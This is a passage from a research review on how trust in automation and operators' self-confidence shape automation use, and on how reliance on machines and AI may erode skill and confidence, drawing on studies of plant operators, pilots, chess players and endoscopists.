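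The model's fit depended heavily on the threshold. In one condition, setting it to zero made the simulated operators switch back and forth constantly, and the fit dropped to 6%. Setting it too high kept them from ever changing their first decision, and the fit was 4%. This is decent evidence for some kind of threshold. But the good fits are less impressive than they look, because Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for values that fitted these same data. They acknowledge that the model needs testing on other tasks.

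The simulated operators also produced the S-shaped curve. On a scale where ability runs from 0 to 1, the equation that Gao and Lee fitted to it is:

chance of using automatic control = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (T − SC + 0.09)))

This gives about 61% when trust and confidence are equal, 88% when trust is 0.3 higher, and 25% when it is 0.3 lower. The figure is above 50% at equality because Gao and Lee gave the simulated operators a bias towards automation, which the real operators also seemed to have.

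### What operators don't find out

In Gao and Lee's model, operators update their beliefs only with information they can see. In this plant they could see how well they controlled it manually only while they were doing so. There are therefore two rules for the operator's belief about their own ability. During manual control, the belief moves towards the truth:

new belief = old belief + (1/b₁) × (true ability − old belief)

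During automatic control, it drifts back towards whatever the operator believed at the start:

new belief = old belief + (1/b₀) × (initial belief − old belief)

The constants b₁ and b₀ set how slowly these changes happen. Suppose an operator's true ability is 0.8 but they think it is 0.4, and b₁ is 2. Over three periods of manual control, the belief rises to 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.75. But if they rate the machine at 0.7, their preference settles around +0.3 in its favour and they have no reason to switch it off. Their belief about their own ability then stays at 0.4 indefinitely, although they would do better than the machine. Bandura described something similar in people who depend on a more capable person.

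Under the same rules, operators' skill could fade without their noticing. The second equation does not include true ability, so a loss of skill does not change their confidence until they next take over.

This is a prediction of the model, not a finding. We can learn little from See's data about what happens to confidence during long stretches of automatic control, because changing b₀ barely affected the fit. Real operators can also learn about themselves in other ways, such as from simulator sessions and colleagues' comments.

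Some evidence supports the other half of the idea, that people revise their confidence when they do the work themselves. Participants who had the informative sound became slightly less confident when faults affected manual control and slightly more confident when the plant returned to normal. Their confidence rose much more when they used manual control during faults in the automation. With the informative sound, the simulated confidence followed the real ratings closely, with a correlation of .86, although the real figures were averages from only six people. With unrelated noise instead, the correlation was .47, mainly because one participant lost confidence sharply when the fault began.

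In the simulations, operators' initial doubts about themselves also had more effect than their initial doubts about the machine. Every trial began in automatic control, so the simulated operators saw how well the automation performed even if they expected little of it. Those who began with little confidence in themselves often never got the evidence of their own ability that would have changed their minds.

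Operators can miss information about a machine when they don't use it. Gao and Lee contrast an air traffic controller's radar, which the controller can watch without acting on it, with a photocopier's automatic sorter, which people can judge only by using it. An operator who has stopped using a machine like the sorter won't notice that it has improved. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why trust recovered slowly after faults in some experiments, including Lee and Moray's work with a pump, and quickly in others.

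Gao and Lee describe self-confidence as changing from moment to moment and self-efficacy as an enduring personality trait. Their description of self-efficacy fits general self-efficacy, but not the task-specific belief that Bandura studied.

### Does the rule hold?

The rule has held up fairly well for choices between automatic and manual control. Trust also seems to matter more when the alternative is a machine than when it is a person. In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let participants hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust predicted handing over more strongly when participants knew they were dealing with a machine. With the supposed human, they were also influenced by how trustworthy they thought they appeared. The researchers suggested that people may feel solely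 responsible for the outcome when they work with a machine, but share the responsibility with a human partner.

The difference between trust and self-confidence (T - SC) does not show how high either rating is. An operator who rates both the machine and themselves 9 out of 10 has a T - SC of zero, and so does one who rates both 2, but the second has no good option. Lee and See describe drivers whose workload increased because they had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves. Williams and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation, although their T - SC may also be close to zero. For this reason, the model Williams and colleagues developed tracks trust and self-confidence separately.

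People may make poor choices even when the T - SC rule predicts those choices correctly. In experiments from the 1990s, Victor Riley found that people's confidence affected their use of automation but did not track their competence. Suppose someone performs a task correctly 70% of the time, believes the figure is 90%, and correctly estimates the machine's accuracy at 80%. Under the rule, they will do the task themselves and lose ten percentage points of accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time but believes the figure is 70% will hand the task over and lose the same amount. Riley also found that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did, so long experience may shift trust too.

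The gap between confidence and competence complicates designing machines that use the rule. Williams and colleagues describe a system by Saeidi and Wang for sharing control of drones. It estimates trust from the robot's performance and self-confidence from the human's performance, then adjusts the level of automation to keep the difference between the two within set limits. If Riley is right, a human's performance is a poor guide to their self-confidence. The system might still divide the work sensibly, perhaps more sensibly than the human would, but it could hand control to someone who didn't feel ready.

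Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, recalls a suggestion by Thomas Sheridan that depending on a machine increases people's trust in it, because they want to trust the things they depend on. If so, some of the link between ratings and use arises because people adjust their ratings to match what they have been doing. This affects ratings made before each choice less than ratings collected at the end of a session.

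### Difficulty and workload

Patton noticed that existing research did not clearly show the expected increase in automation use as tasks get harder. When an aid was always present, task difficulty, the aid's accuracy, and people's trust in it and past experience with it all affected how much they depended on it. When people could choose whether to use the automation, a small number of studies suggested that trust and self-confidence together affected their choice, but difficulty and accuracy did not.

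Patton ran three experiments on automation that people could choose to use. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing two tasks at once, in an easier and a harder version. Those with more trust and less self-confidence used the automation more, as the rule predicts. The harder version did not increase use, but it didn't lower self-confidence either, so the result is weak evidence against an effect of difficulty. If difficulty affects use by making people doubt themselves, a version that leaves their confidence intact should have no effect.

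The second experiment used a wider range of difficulty. Participants looked for hostile ships at four levels, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. People may respond to difficulty only when the change is large enough to notice. Trust and self-confidence were again related to use, but Patton asked about them only at the end, so this experiment couldn't show whether they changed with difficulty.

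Patton's third experiment used the same task to separate its difficulty from the workload people perceived. Both perceived workload and changes in trust minus self-confidence (T - SC) influenced the use of automation, which suggests that the 1994 equation lacks a term for perceived workload. A pilot may remain quite sure they could fly the approach by hand but still engage the autopilot, because talking to air traffic control and dealing with a warning light leave them less attention for flying.

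### Switching a machine on and agreeing with it

T - SC was meant for choices such as whether to turn on an autopilot, where more automatic control means less manual control. A passport officer who uses software to compare faces doesn't have to choose between their own judgment and the software. The software may show its answer for every traveller, and the officer can also look at the faces and decide what to do with that answer.

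This may explain the clearest exception to the rule. In a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer, which Williams and colleagues summarise, people who had to decide whether a signal was present relied on the system even though they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Under the T - SC rule, they should have done the task on their own.

Relying on a less accurate source can be sensible if it makes different mistakes. Suppose signals appear on half the trials, and a person alone would be right 84% of the time and the system 77%. If their errors are independent and the person gives each source the right weight, their combined accuracy would be about 89% under signal detection theory. A person who followed the T - SC rule strictly would stay at 84%. Wiczorek and Meyer's participants may not have combined the two sources this well, but relying on the system was not in itself an error.

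People can also trust some of an aid's answers more than others. Patton uses "compliance" for agreeing with an aid when it reports a target, and "reliance", in a narrow sense, for agreeing when it reports nothing. Frequent false alarms make people respond to the aid's alarms more slowly or not at all, while missed targets make them less willing to believe the aid when it reports nothing. A single trust rating hides this difference, and a single self-confidence rating may similarly hide that an officer is good at spotting impostors but bad at clearing honest travellers whose photographs are old.

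Agreement is also harder to interpret than switching a machine on, because an officer who ignores the software completely will still often agree with it. If a task has two possible answers, and the officer and the software are each right 80% of the time with independent errors, they will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so the officer will appear to follow the software 68% of the time. Someone who agrees with it in 75% of cases may therefore be relying on it very little. Patton notes that people often make a team less accurate than the automation alone by rejecting its correct answers. To find out whether too much self-confidence is the reason, researchers need to record the person's own answer before showing the machine's, then look at what happens when the two disagree.

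## How working with a machine changes confidence

The T - SC rule starts from an operator's self-confidence and predicts whether they will use the machine. But using the machine can also change their self-confidence, sometimes within an hour. This can happen as operators see their results get better or worse, compare themselves with the machine, and judge whether they or the machine caused a mistake.

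### Starting by hand or with the machine

In *Adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence in fault management of time-critical tasks*, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) had operators deal with faults in a simulated heating system. According to Patton, operators who did the task by hand before using the automation were more confident in their own performance than those who started with the automation. This fits Bandura's theory, because people who have already succeeded by hand have a mastery experience before they start using the automation. The automation's reliability affected operators' trust but not their self-confidence.

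De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) also found an order effect, in a study of errors in route planning, but it seems to be in the opposite direction. Participants could plan routes themselves or use an automated planner, and trust minus self-confidence (T - SC) was lower among those who had started with the automation. If the only effect of starting by hand were to raise self-confidence, T - SC should have been lower among those who started by hand.

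The two results are compatible if starting by hand also raises trust. Someone who has struggled to plan a route may be more impressed by an automatic planner than someone who had it from the beginning. For example, people who start by hand might rate themselves 7 and the planner 8, while people who start with the planner rate both at 6. The first group is more self-confident, as in Moray's study, and also has the higher T - SC, as in de Vries's.

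Patton also tested the effect of order in the warehouse experiment, with 155 students, five of whom she excluded. They watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full, while also matching package codes. An aid displayed "DISPATCH", but in every 15 trucks it missed one and gave one false alarm. Students did one block with the aid and one without, in either order, and then chose whether to have it for the next block.

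Students who started by hand chose the aid more often than those who started with it, the opposite of what Patton expected. The difference was statistically significant, but not by much (p = .04). Patton suggests that the aid's benefits were easier to notice after doing the task without it. Self-confidence exceeded trust by about the same amount in both groups (1.00 and 1.03 points).

This evidence against an effect on confidence is weaker than it looks. Patton asked for the ratings after the choice block to avoid influencing the choice. By then all the students had practised and worked both with and without the aid, so an early difference in confidence could have disappeared before she measured it.

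### Credit and blame

A good result with a machine can raise a person's opinion of the machine, of themselves, or of both. Attribution theory is the psychological study of how people explain such outcomes.

People judge a machine partly by comparing it with themselves. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an experiment in which 75 people looked at 150 pictures and later completed 40 memory trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, rated how sure they were, saw a computer's suggestion and then chose again. After learning whether their final answer was right, they rated their trust in the computer.

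Correct advice from the computer raised people's trust in it more when their own first answer had been wrong. Wrong advice lowered trust more when their final answer was also wrong, and marginally more when their first answer had been right. These trust results don't show whether people lost confidence in their own memory. People rated their certainty about each answer before seeing the advice, which is different from rating their general ability at the task.

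Williams and colleagues recruited 367 people online to play a game in which they used a mouse to steer a penguin across a screen as quickly as possible while avoiding six obstacles. They excluded 27 people who seemed not to be trying. The remaining 340 each completed ten trials after a practice round.

Before each trial, players chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant", which multiplied their mouse input by a fixed number. Settings of 0.7 to 0.9 damped the movement, 1.0 to 1.2 left it roughly unchanged, and 1.3 to 1.5 amplified it. Damping might help a player who tended to overshoot but hinder one who already steered well. The setting changed after the fifth trial, and nobody told the players what it was. After each trial, they rated their trust in the assistant and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

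Players reported lower self-confidence in trials with more collisions. Compared with a trial without collisions, self-confidence ratings were 7.5 points lower in a trial with one collision and 23.5 points lower in a trial with four, after adjusting for trust, game time and whether the assistant was on. Collisions had no statistically significant relationship with trust. Players seem to have treated a crash as evidence about their own ability, even though the assistant may have been altering their steering.

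Self-confidence was also 4.9 points lower on trials with the assistant on than on trials with it off, after the same kind of adjustment. Players may have given the assistant some of the credit for good runs. They may also have turned it on when they already felt unsure, so the difference doesn't show that the assistant lowered their confidence.

### A model with four hidden states

Williams and colleagues then built a model of how trust and self-confidence change together. On each trial, a player is in one of four states, which combine low or high trust with low or high self-confidence. Nobody can observe these states directly, so the model infers them from the player's self-confidence rating and whether they turned the assistant on.

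The model contains two main sets of probabilities. One gives the chance that a player in each state will turn the assistant on or report high confidence. The other gives the chance of moving to high or low trust, and to high or low confidence, after each kind of trial. There are 18 kinds of trial, because collisions can rise, fall or stay the same, game time can rise or fall, and the assistant can have any of three ranges of settings.

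The model has 152 probabilities. Four starting states and 18 kinds of trial give 72 probabilities for changes in trust and another 72 for changes in confidence. Six more describe players' choices and ratings, and two describe where players start. To fit the model, the researchers used a search algorithm to find the probabilities that made the players' sequences of choices and ratings most likely. Repeating the search from different random starting points gave almost identical results.

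Once fitted, the model can estimate a player's state from their behaviour. Players had a 39% chance of starting with high confidence. A confident player reported high confidence 91% of the time, and an unconfident one did so 5.5% of the time. If a player's first rating is high, then, ignoring their choice about the assistant, the chance that they are in a high-confidence state becomes:

0.393 × 0.910 / (0.393 × 0.910 + 0.607 × 0.055) ≈ 91%

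The model also gives the chance that players in each state will turn the assistant on:

| Trust | Self-confidence | Chance of using the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 51% |
| High | Low | 50% |
| Low | High | 10% |
| High | High | 89% |

Confident players used the assistant when they trusted it and avoided it when they didn't. Unconfident players were about equally likely to use it or not, regardless of how much they trusted it. These results are hard to reconcile with predicting use from trust minus self-confidence (T - SC). That difference would predict the most use from players with high trust and low confidence, and similar use whether both ratings are low or both are high.

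Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches by calculating the area under the curve for each. This is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trial on which the player used the assistant than to one on which they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The area was 0.72 for the model and 0.58 for T - SC.

However, the comparison gave the model an advantage, because it had 152 adjustable probabilities fitted to the same players and could learn from each player's choices. The T - SC score used only the difference between two ratings, without the terms for past use and individual bias in Lee and Moray's full equation. The difference alone predicted poorly in this game, but the full equation might have done better. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which feature of their model produced the improvement.

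### What happens after a bad run

The table below gives the model's estimated chances of high trust and high confidence on the next trial when the assistant damps the mouse and the player has more collisions and a slower time than before.

| State before | Chance of high trust next | Chance of high confidence next |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust, low confidence | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Low trust, high confidence | 0.4% | 99.5% |
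| High trust, low confidence | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| High trust, high confidence | 31.8% | 98.7% |

A player in the top row did worse and remained unconfident, but was almost certain to come to trust the assistant. Williams and colleagues infer that such players blamed themselves. A player in the bottom row nearly always stayed confident but had a 68% chance of losing trust in the assistant, which suggests that such players blamed it.

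Combining this table with the previous one gives each player's chance of using the assistant on the next trial. The model multiplies the chance of the new trust level by the chance of the new confidence level to get the chance of each new state. A player in the bottom row has a 0.318 × 0.987 = 31% chance of keeping both high trust and high confidence, and a 0.682 × 0.987 = 67% chance of having low trust and high confidence. Their chance of using the assistant therefore drops from 89% to roughly 35% (0.31 × 89% + 0.67 × 10%, plus less than one percentage point from the small chance that their confidence fell). For the player in the top row, the chance stays at about 50%.

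When players with low trust and low confidence performed worse, their trust had at least a 98% chance of rising and their confidence had a more than 99% chance of staying low, in all three ranges of settings. But when these players improved on both measures, their chance of gaining trust was 99.8% with damping, 1.6% with the near-normal settings and 55% with amplification. Players blaming themselves and crediting the assistant could explain parts of this, but such large differences make a simple explanation based on attribution less convincing.

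Both low and high confidence tended to persist from one trial to the next. Whatever happened on a trial, an unconfident player had at least a 66% chance of staying unconfident, and usually a much higher one, while a confident player had at least an 81% chance of staying confident. The model therefore doesn't show that confidence is easier to lose than to regain.

Players' self-confidence can be very stable from one trial to the next and still change over a whole game. If an unconfident player had a 95% chance of staying unconfident at each transition between trials, the chance of staying unconfident through nine transitions would be 0.95 to the power of 9, or 63%. More than a third of such players would therefore become confident at some point. In the experiment, average self-confidence rose as players improved.

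### How far to trust the model

The changes in trust among unconfident players are the least certain part of the results. Williams and colleagues kept players' trust ratings as a check and did not use them to fit the model. The model inferred trust largely from use of the assistant, and unconfident players used it about half the time whether their trust was high or low. Their choices therefore provided almost no direct information about their level of trust.

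The players' own ratings show a smaller difference. Among those who reported low trust, people with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use the assistant than people with high self-confidence. In the states inferred by the model, the corresponding chances of using it are 51% and 10%. Some mismatch is reasonable because a single rating is an imperfect measure, but the 51% figure comes from the model rather than the raw ratings.

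The paper's discussion conflicts with its full tables. According to the discussion, players with high trust very probably lost it after a worse performance with the near-normal or amplifying settings, however confident they were. The tables show this only for unconfident players. Confident players kept their trust with probabilities of 94% and 97%, so the tendency to blame the assistant in the worked example depended on the damping setting.

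Many of the probabilities are also estimated from limited data. The 340 players completed 3,400 trials, which the model divides among 72 combinations of starting state and trial type, an average of fewer than 50 trials each. Estimates such as 99.8% are therefore much less precise than they appear. Repeated fits differed little, which shows that the search found a stable answer for these data, but another group of players might produce a different one.

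The model was also fairly weak at identifying confidence. Comparing its inferred states with players' own ratings gave an area under the curve of 0.62 for self-confidence and 0.69 for trust. The self-confidence figure is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the model used self-confidence ratings as an input.

Another limitation is that the model includes only whether performance improved or worsened. It treats a skilled player who goes from no collisions to one the same as a poor player who goes from four to five, though these players would probably draw different conclusions about themselves. The researchers also did not ask players whom they blamed, so the attributions are an interpretation of how the states changed.

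### Blaming oneself for a poor AI

Chong and colleagues (2022) found more direct evidence of misplaced blame in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. Participants solved chess puzzles with suggestions from an AI whose quality varied, while the researchers tracked participants' confidence in the AI and in themselves. Whether participants accepted a suggestion depended more on their self-confidence than on their confidence in the AI.

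People who solved chess puzzles with help from a poor AI often blamed themselves for its errors. This can start a vicious cycle in which a person accepts a bad suggestion, gets the puzzle wrong and concludes that they are bad at chess. Their lower self-confidence then makes them more willing to accept the next suggestion, which is also likely to be bad.

Results from the penguin game support the beginning of this cycle better than the end. Players who were doing badly and had little confidence often seemed to blame themselves. But losing confidence would raise the chance of using the assistant only for players who distrusted it, from 10% to about 50%, and would lower it from 89% to about 50% for players who trusted it. The difference may come from the tasks. A chess player who doubts their own ability can let the AI pick the move, whereas a penguin player has to steer with or without the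 assistant.

Moray's finding that the automation's reliability did not affect self-confidence also seems to conflict with Chong's. The results may differ because an operator who can see that the automation has failed has little reason to blame themselves, while a person solving a chess puzzle makes the final decision and may think they should have spotted the mistake. If so, self-blame should be more common when a machine advises and a person decides than when the machine visibly does the whole job. An experiment could test this by giving people the same errors in both situations.

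### Taking on the AI's confidence

An AI can also change people's confidence by displaying how sure it is, without affecting their results. In a randomized experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li and colleagues, 2025), people made decisions with an AI, and their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence. The effect could persist after the AI was gone.

This changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time and feels 60% sure might feel 70% sure of their own answers after working with an AI that reports 85% confidence. They would then be overconfident, because they are no better at the task. If they had been underconfident to begin with, at 50%, a rise to 60% would have made their confidence more accurate.

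Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the alignment between people's confidence and the AI's, probably because people who know their own results have less need to take a cue from the AI. Many real decisions lack such feedback. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, and by then may not remember how sure they were or how the software rated its confidence.

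The effect also differs from the attribution effects in the chess and penguin studies. Those effects require people to judge who caused a success or failure, but the AI's display of confidence may be enough to produce this one. In Bandura's terms, it is closer to persuasion than to mastery experience. Bandura expected confidence gained through persuasion to fade once people failed at the task, but it may last if nobody tells them that they have failed.

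### When small changes could add up

Whether any of these effects grows over months depends on how much of a change survives until the next time the person works with the machine. A simple equation from later work at the same laboratory as the penguin study helps to show why. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, modelled 16 people in a driving simulator, using equations of the form:

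next value = a × current value + b × task complexity + c

The constant a determines how much of the current value carries over. The researchers allowed only values of a between −1 and 1, so any temporary disturbance eventually fades. They fitted separate equations for each driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload, but not for self-confidence.

If self-confidence behaved in a similar way, each session with a machine might lower it by 2 points, with a proportion a of the accumulated loss surviving to the next session. After n sessions, the total loss would be:

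2 × (1 − aⁿ) / (1 − a)

With a at 0.5, the loss levels off at 4 points. With a at 0.9, it reaches 17.6 points after 20 sessions and later levels off at 20. If nothing fades between sessions, it reaches 40 points after 20 sessions and keeps growing. The effect of one session is the same in all three cases, so a one-session experiment cannot distinguish between them.

Self-blame may well build up over time, because it can lead people to accept more bad advice and then blame themselves for the failures that follow. When feedback is rare, an AI's influence on people's confidence could also build up, but this would move their confidence towards the AI's level and not necessarily lower it. The effect of starting with automation could last if it made people reluctant to try the task by hand, but it would probably shrink if they had to do so regularly. The response to a single bad run in the penguin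 game seems less likely to last, since another run follows almost immediately.

None of these experiments shows that long use of a machine erodes confidence. Moray's and de Vries's studies compared different orders of experience, and Patton's students all worked both with and without the aid. In the penguin game everyone had the assistant available, so there was no comparison group without it. Li's experiment came closest by measuring people's confidence after removing the AI, but it did not follow them for months.

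## How skills fade when a machine does the work

Long use of a machine could change people's skill as well as their confidence. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which in a chemical plant is mostly supervision. Failures are rare, so operators get little practice at controlling the plant. But something is usually wrong when they do take over, so they need more skill than usual.

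Bainbridge wrote that experienced operators move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while novices overshoot and the output swings back and forth around the target. She expected the skill of judging the size and timing of adjustments to suffer most from lack of use, so an expert who had spent years monitoring might control the plant like a novice again. Such an operator would also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading came from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment.

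Automation can also weaken operators' knowledge of the plant, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it. Most people supervising automated plants in 1983 had started out as manual operators, and Bainbridge worried that they were relying on skills their successors would never have. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

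A supervisor who suddenly has to take over can do badly even if they haven't lost any skill, because they may not know what state the plant is in. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

### Three reasons for doing worse without the machine

People may do badly without a machine because their skill has faded. Or they may never have learned the skill, because the machine did the work while they were supposed to be learning. Or they may still have the skill but make less effort once the help is gone.

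Each explanation needs different evidence. To show decay, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period of disuse, or compare similar people who have had different amounts of practice. To show that a machine prevents learning, they have to compare people who learn with the machine and people who learn without it. Reduced effort can appear within minutes, and it should shrink if people have a good reason to try, such as payment for correct answers.

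A simple equation can describe both decay and failure to learn:

next skill = skill + g × p × (100 − skill) − d × (1 − p) × skill

Skill runs from 0 to 100, and p is the share of the work the person does by hand. The constant g sets how quickly practice builds skill, and d sets how quickly disuse erodes it. Practice adds less skill as a person nears 100, because there is less left to learn.

This example uses invented numbers, with steps of one month and g = 0.2. One skill fades slowly (d = 0.01) and another quickly (d = 0.05). If an experienced pilot starts at 90 and does 10% of the work by hand, the slow-fading skill after a month is 90 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.9 × 90 = 89.4.

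| Pilot and skill | Share done by hand | Start | After 1 month | After 12 months | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, slow-fading skill | 10% | 90 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 69.0 |
| Experienced, fast-fading skill | 10% | 90 | 86.2 | 57.2 | 30.8 |
| New, fast-fading skill | 10% | 20 | 20.7 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| New, fast-fading skill | 100% | 20 | 36.0 | 94.5 | 100 |

The new pilot who uses the automation never gets worse but gains only 6 points in a year, while the one who does everything by hand gains about 75. The experienced pilot's fast-fading skill takes years to fall to the same level as the new pilot's. This is the situation Bainbridge feared, in which veterans keep a plant or an airline running well for a while, which hides how little the newcomers are learning.

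Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring such changes with periodic tests in which people work without AI. They subtract the earlier score from the later one and divide by the time between the tests. Over the year in the example, the experienced pilot's fast-fading skill changes by (57.2 − 90) / 12 = −2.7 points a month, a clear warning. But the new pilot's rate with automation is +0.5, and they count any rate of zero or above as a sign that people are keeping their ability. To find the new pilot's problem, they would have to compare that pilot with someone who had learned by hand. The tests also can't separate skill from effort, since a score depends on both. So far, they have tried their measures only in a computer simulation.

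### What pilots and accountants forget

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported an experiment in which pilots learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well if they had first learned to do so thoroughly, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These skills included remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft was, doing mental calculations and recognizing abnormal situations.

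Unlike Mengelkoch's pilots, airline pilots fly all the time and are supposed to check what the automation does, so they could keep their cognitive skills fresh by following along. To find out whether they do, Casner's group tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. All had trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls. Only two said they still practised this even sometimes. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

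The researchers counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude or 10 knots from an assigned speed. They secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures to test whether pilots could recognize faults. A second pilot in the cockpit carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

| Skill | Error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control, during arrival | Off course | 2% (1 of 48) |
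| | Wrong speed | 15% (7 of 48) |
| | Wrong altitude | 10% (5 of 48) |
| Navigation without the computer | Wrong final approach course | 25% (4 of 16) |
| | Misplaced the point for abandoning the approach | 44% (7 of 16) |
| | Descended below the permitted altitude | 19% (3 of 16) |
| | Wrong heading after abandoning the approach | 38% (6 of 16) |
| Failure recognition | Followed a faulty altimeter off the assigned altitude | 75% (12 of 16) |
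| | Followed a faulty heading indicator off course | 38% (6 of 16) |
| | Triggered the stall warning when all airspeed readings were wrong | 94% (15 of 16) |

The corresponding arrival figures with the autopilot on were 0% for course, 8% for speed and 2% for altitude, so the pilots did somewhat worse by hand, though the differences between conditions during arrival were not statistically significant. When pilots abandoned an approach and climbed away, they made speed errors on 38% of assignments with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but on only 6% with both off. Some errors may therefore come from confusion about a partly automated aircraft rather than lost hand-flying skill.

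Only one pilot completed the navigation test without any of these errors. Nearly all could still tune the radio beacons and fly to them, but they made mistakes when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots missed a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

In the failure test, pilots nearly always noticed something was wrong. But about a third didn't compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. When the airspeed readings failed, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only 5 added thrust. Half got at most 2 warnings before they solved the problem, and the others got between 4 and 13.

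Casner's group takes these results as a sign that cognitive skills fade faster than hand-eye skills, as Mengelkoch found. They are probably right, but they tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Many pilots who had never used much automation might also fail to fly without a reliable airspeed reading. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

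About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the autopilot on, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time. This fell to 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and to 6.9% when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (.76). Mind-wandering was not significantly correlated with errors in hand control.

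Casner's group suspects that daydreaming pilots stop following what the automation is doing and so lose the practice they would get from following it. The correlations fit this idea, but easily distracted pilots would also make more errors in the test itself, even if their skills had not faded. With only 16 pilots, the correlation of .56 is also very uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .8.

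*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that pilots with less practice flew worse by hand. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand without a flight director, following the radio signals that guide an aircraft to the runway. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

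This is compatible with Casner's results, mainly because the two groups scored flying differently. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots deviated on average. Suppose one pilot stays within 50 feet of the assigned altitude and another strays by up to 250. Casner's group would have recorded no altitude error for either, but their average deviation scores would differ greatly. Long-haul pilots may therefore lose precision well before they make errors large enough to matter on a normal flight. Casner's group accepts that some of this rustiness exists and says its pilots could use more practice.

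It's harder to say how much of the long-haul pilots' imprecision comes from automation. They make only a few flights a month, so they would get less practice at landing even if they flew every approach by hand. Pilots also don't end up in long-haul fleets at random.

Accountants get much less practice once software takes over their work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team followed accountants who lost a non-AI automated system after using it for more than a decade. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Bainbridge's argument is mostly about rare emergencies, but people can evidently forget everyday work too if a machine does it for long enough. The study covers only one group of accountants after a long period of automation, so it doesn't show how quickly this happens.

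### Do doctors lose skill within months?

The best-known evidence about AI suggests that skills can fade much faster. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

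The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In roughly the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI (145 of 648). The fall was 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

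This observational study used past records, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the later period, counting those with AI. The doctors may have been more hurried or seen a different kind of patient. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing. The known changes in the patients don't explain the fall, though, because more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should have gone up a little.

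Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean. A centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, even if nothing changes. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, of about 12 points. Similarly, the rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later examinations done with AI, a lower rate than before they had AI. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but a loss of unaided skill would not by itself explain it, since doctors had AI to help them in these examinations. Either the AI helped very little, or something was lowering detection both with and without it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025),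 Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

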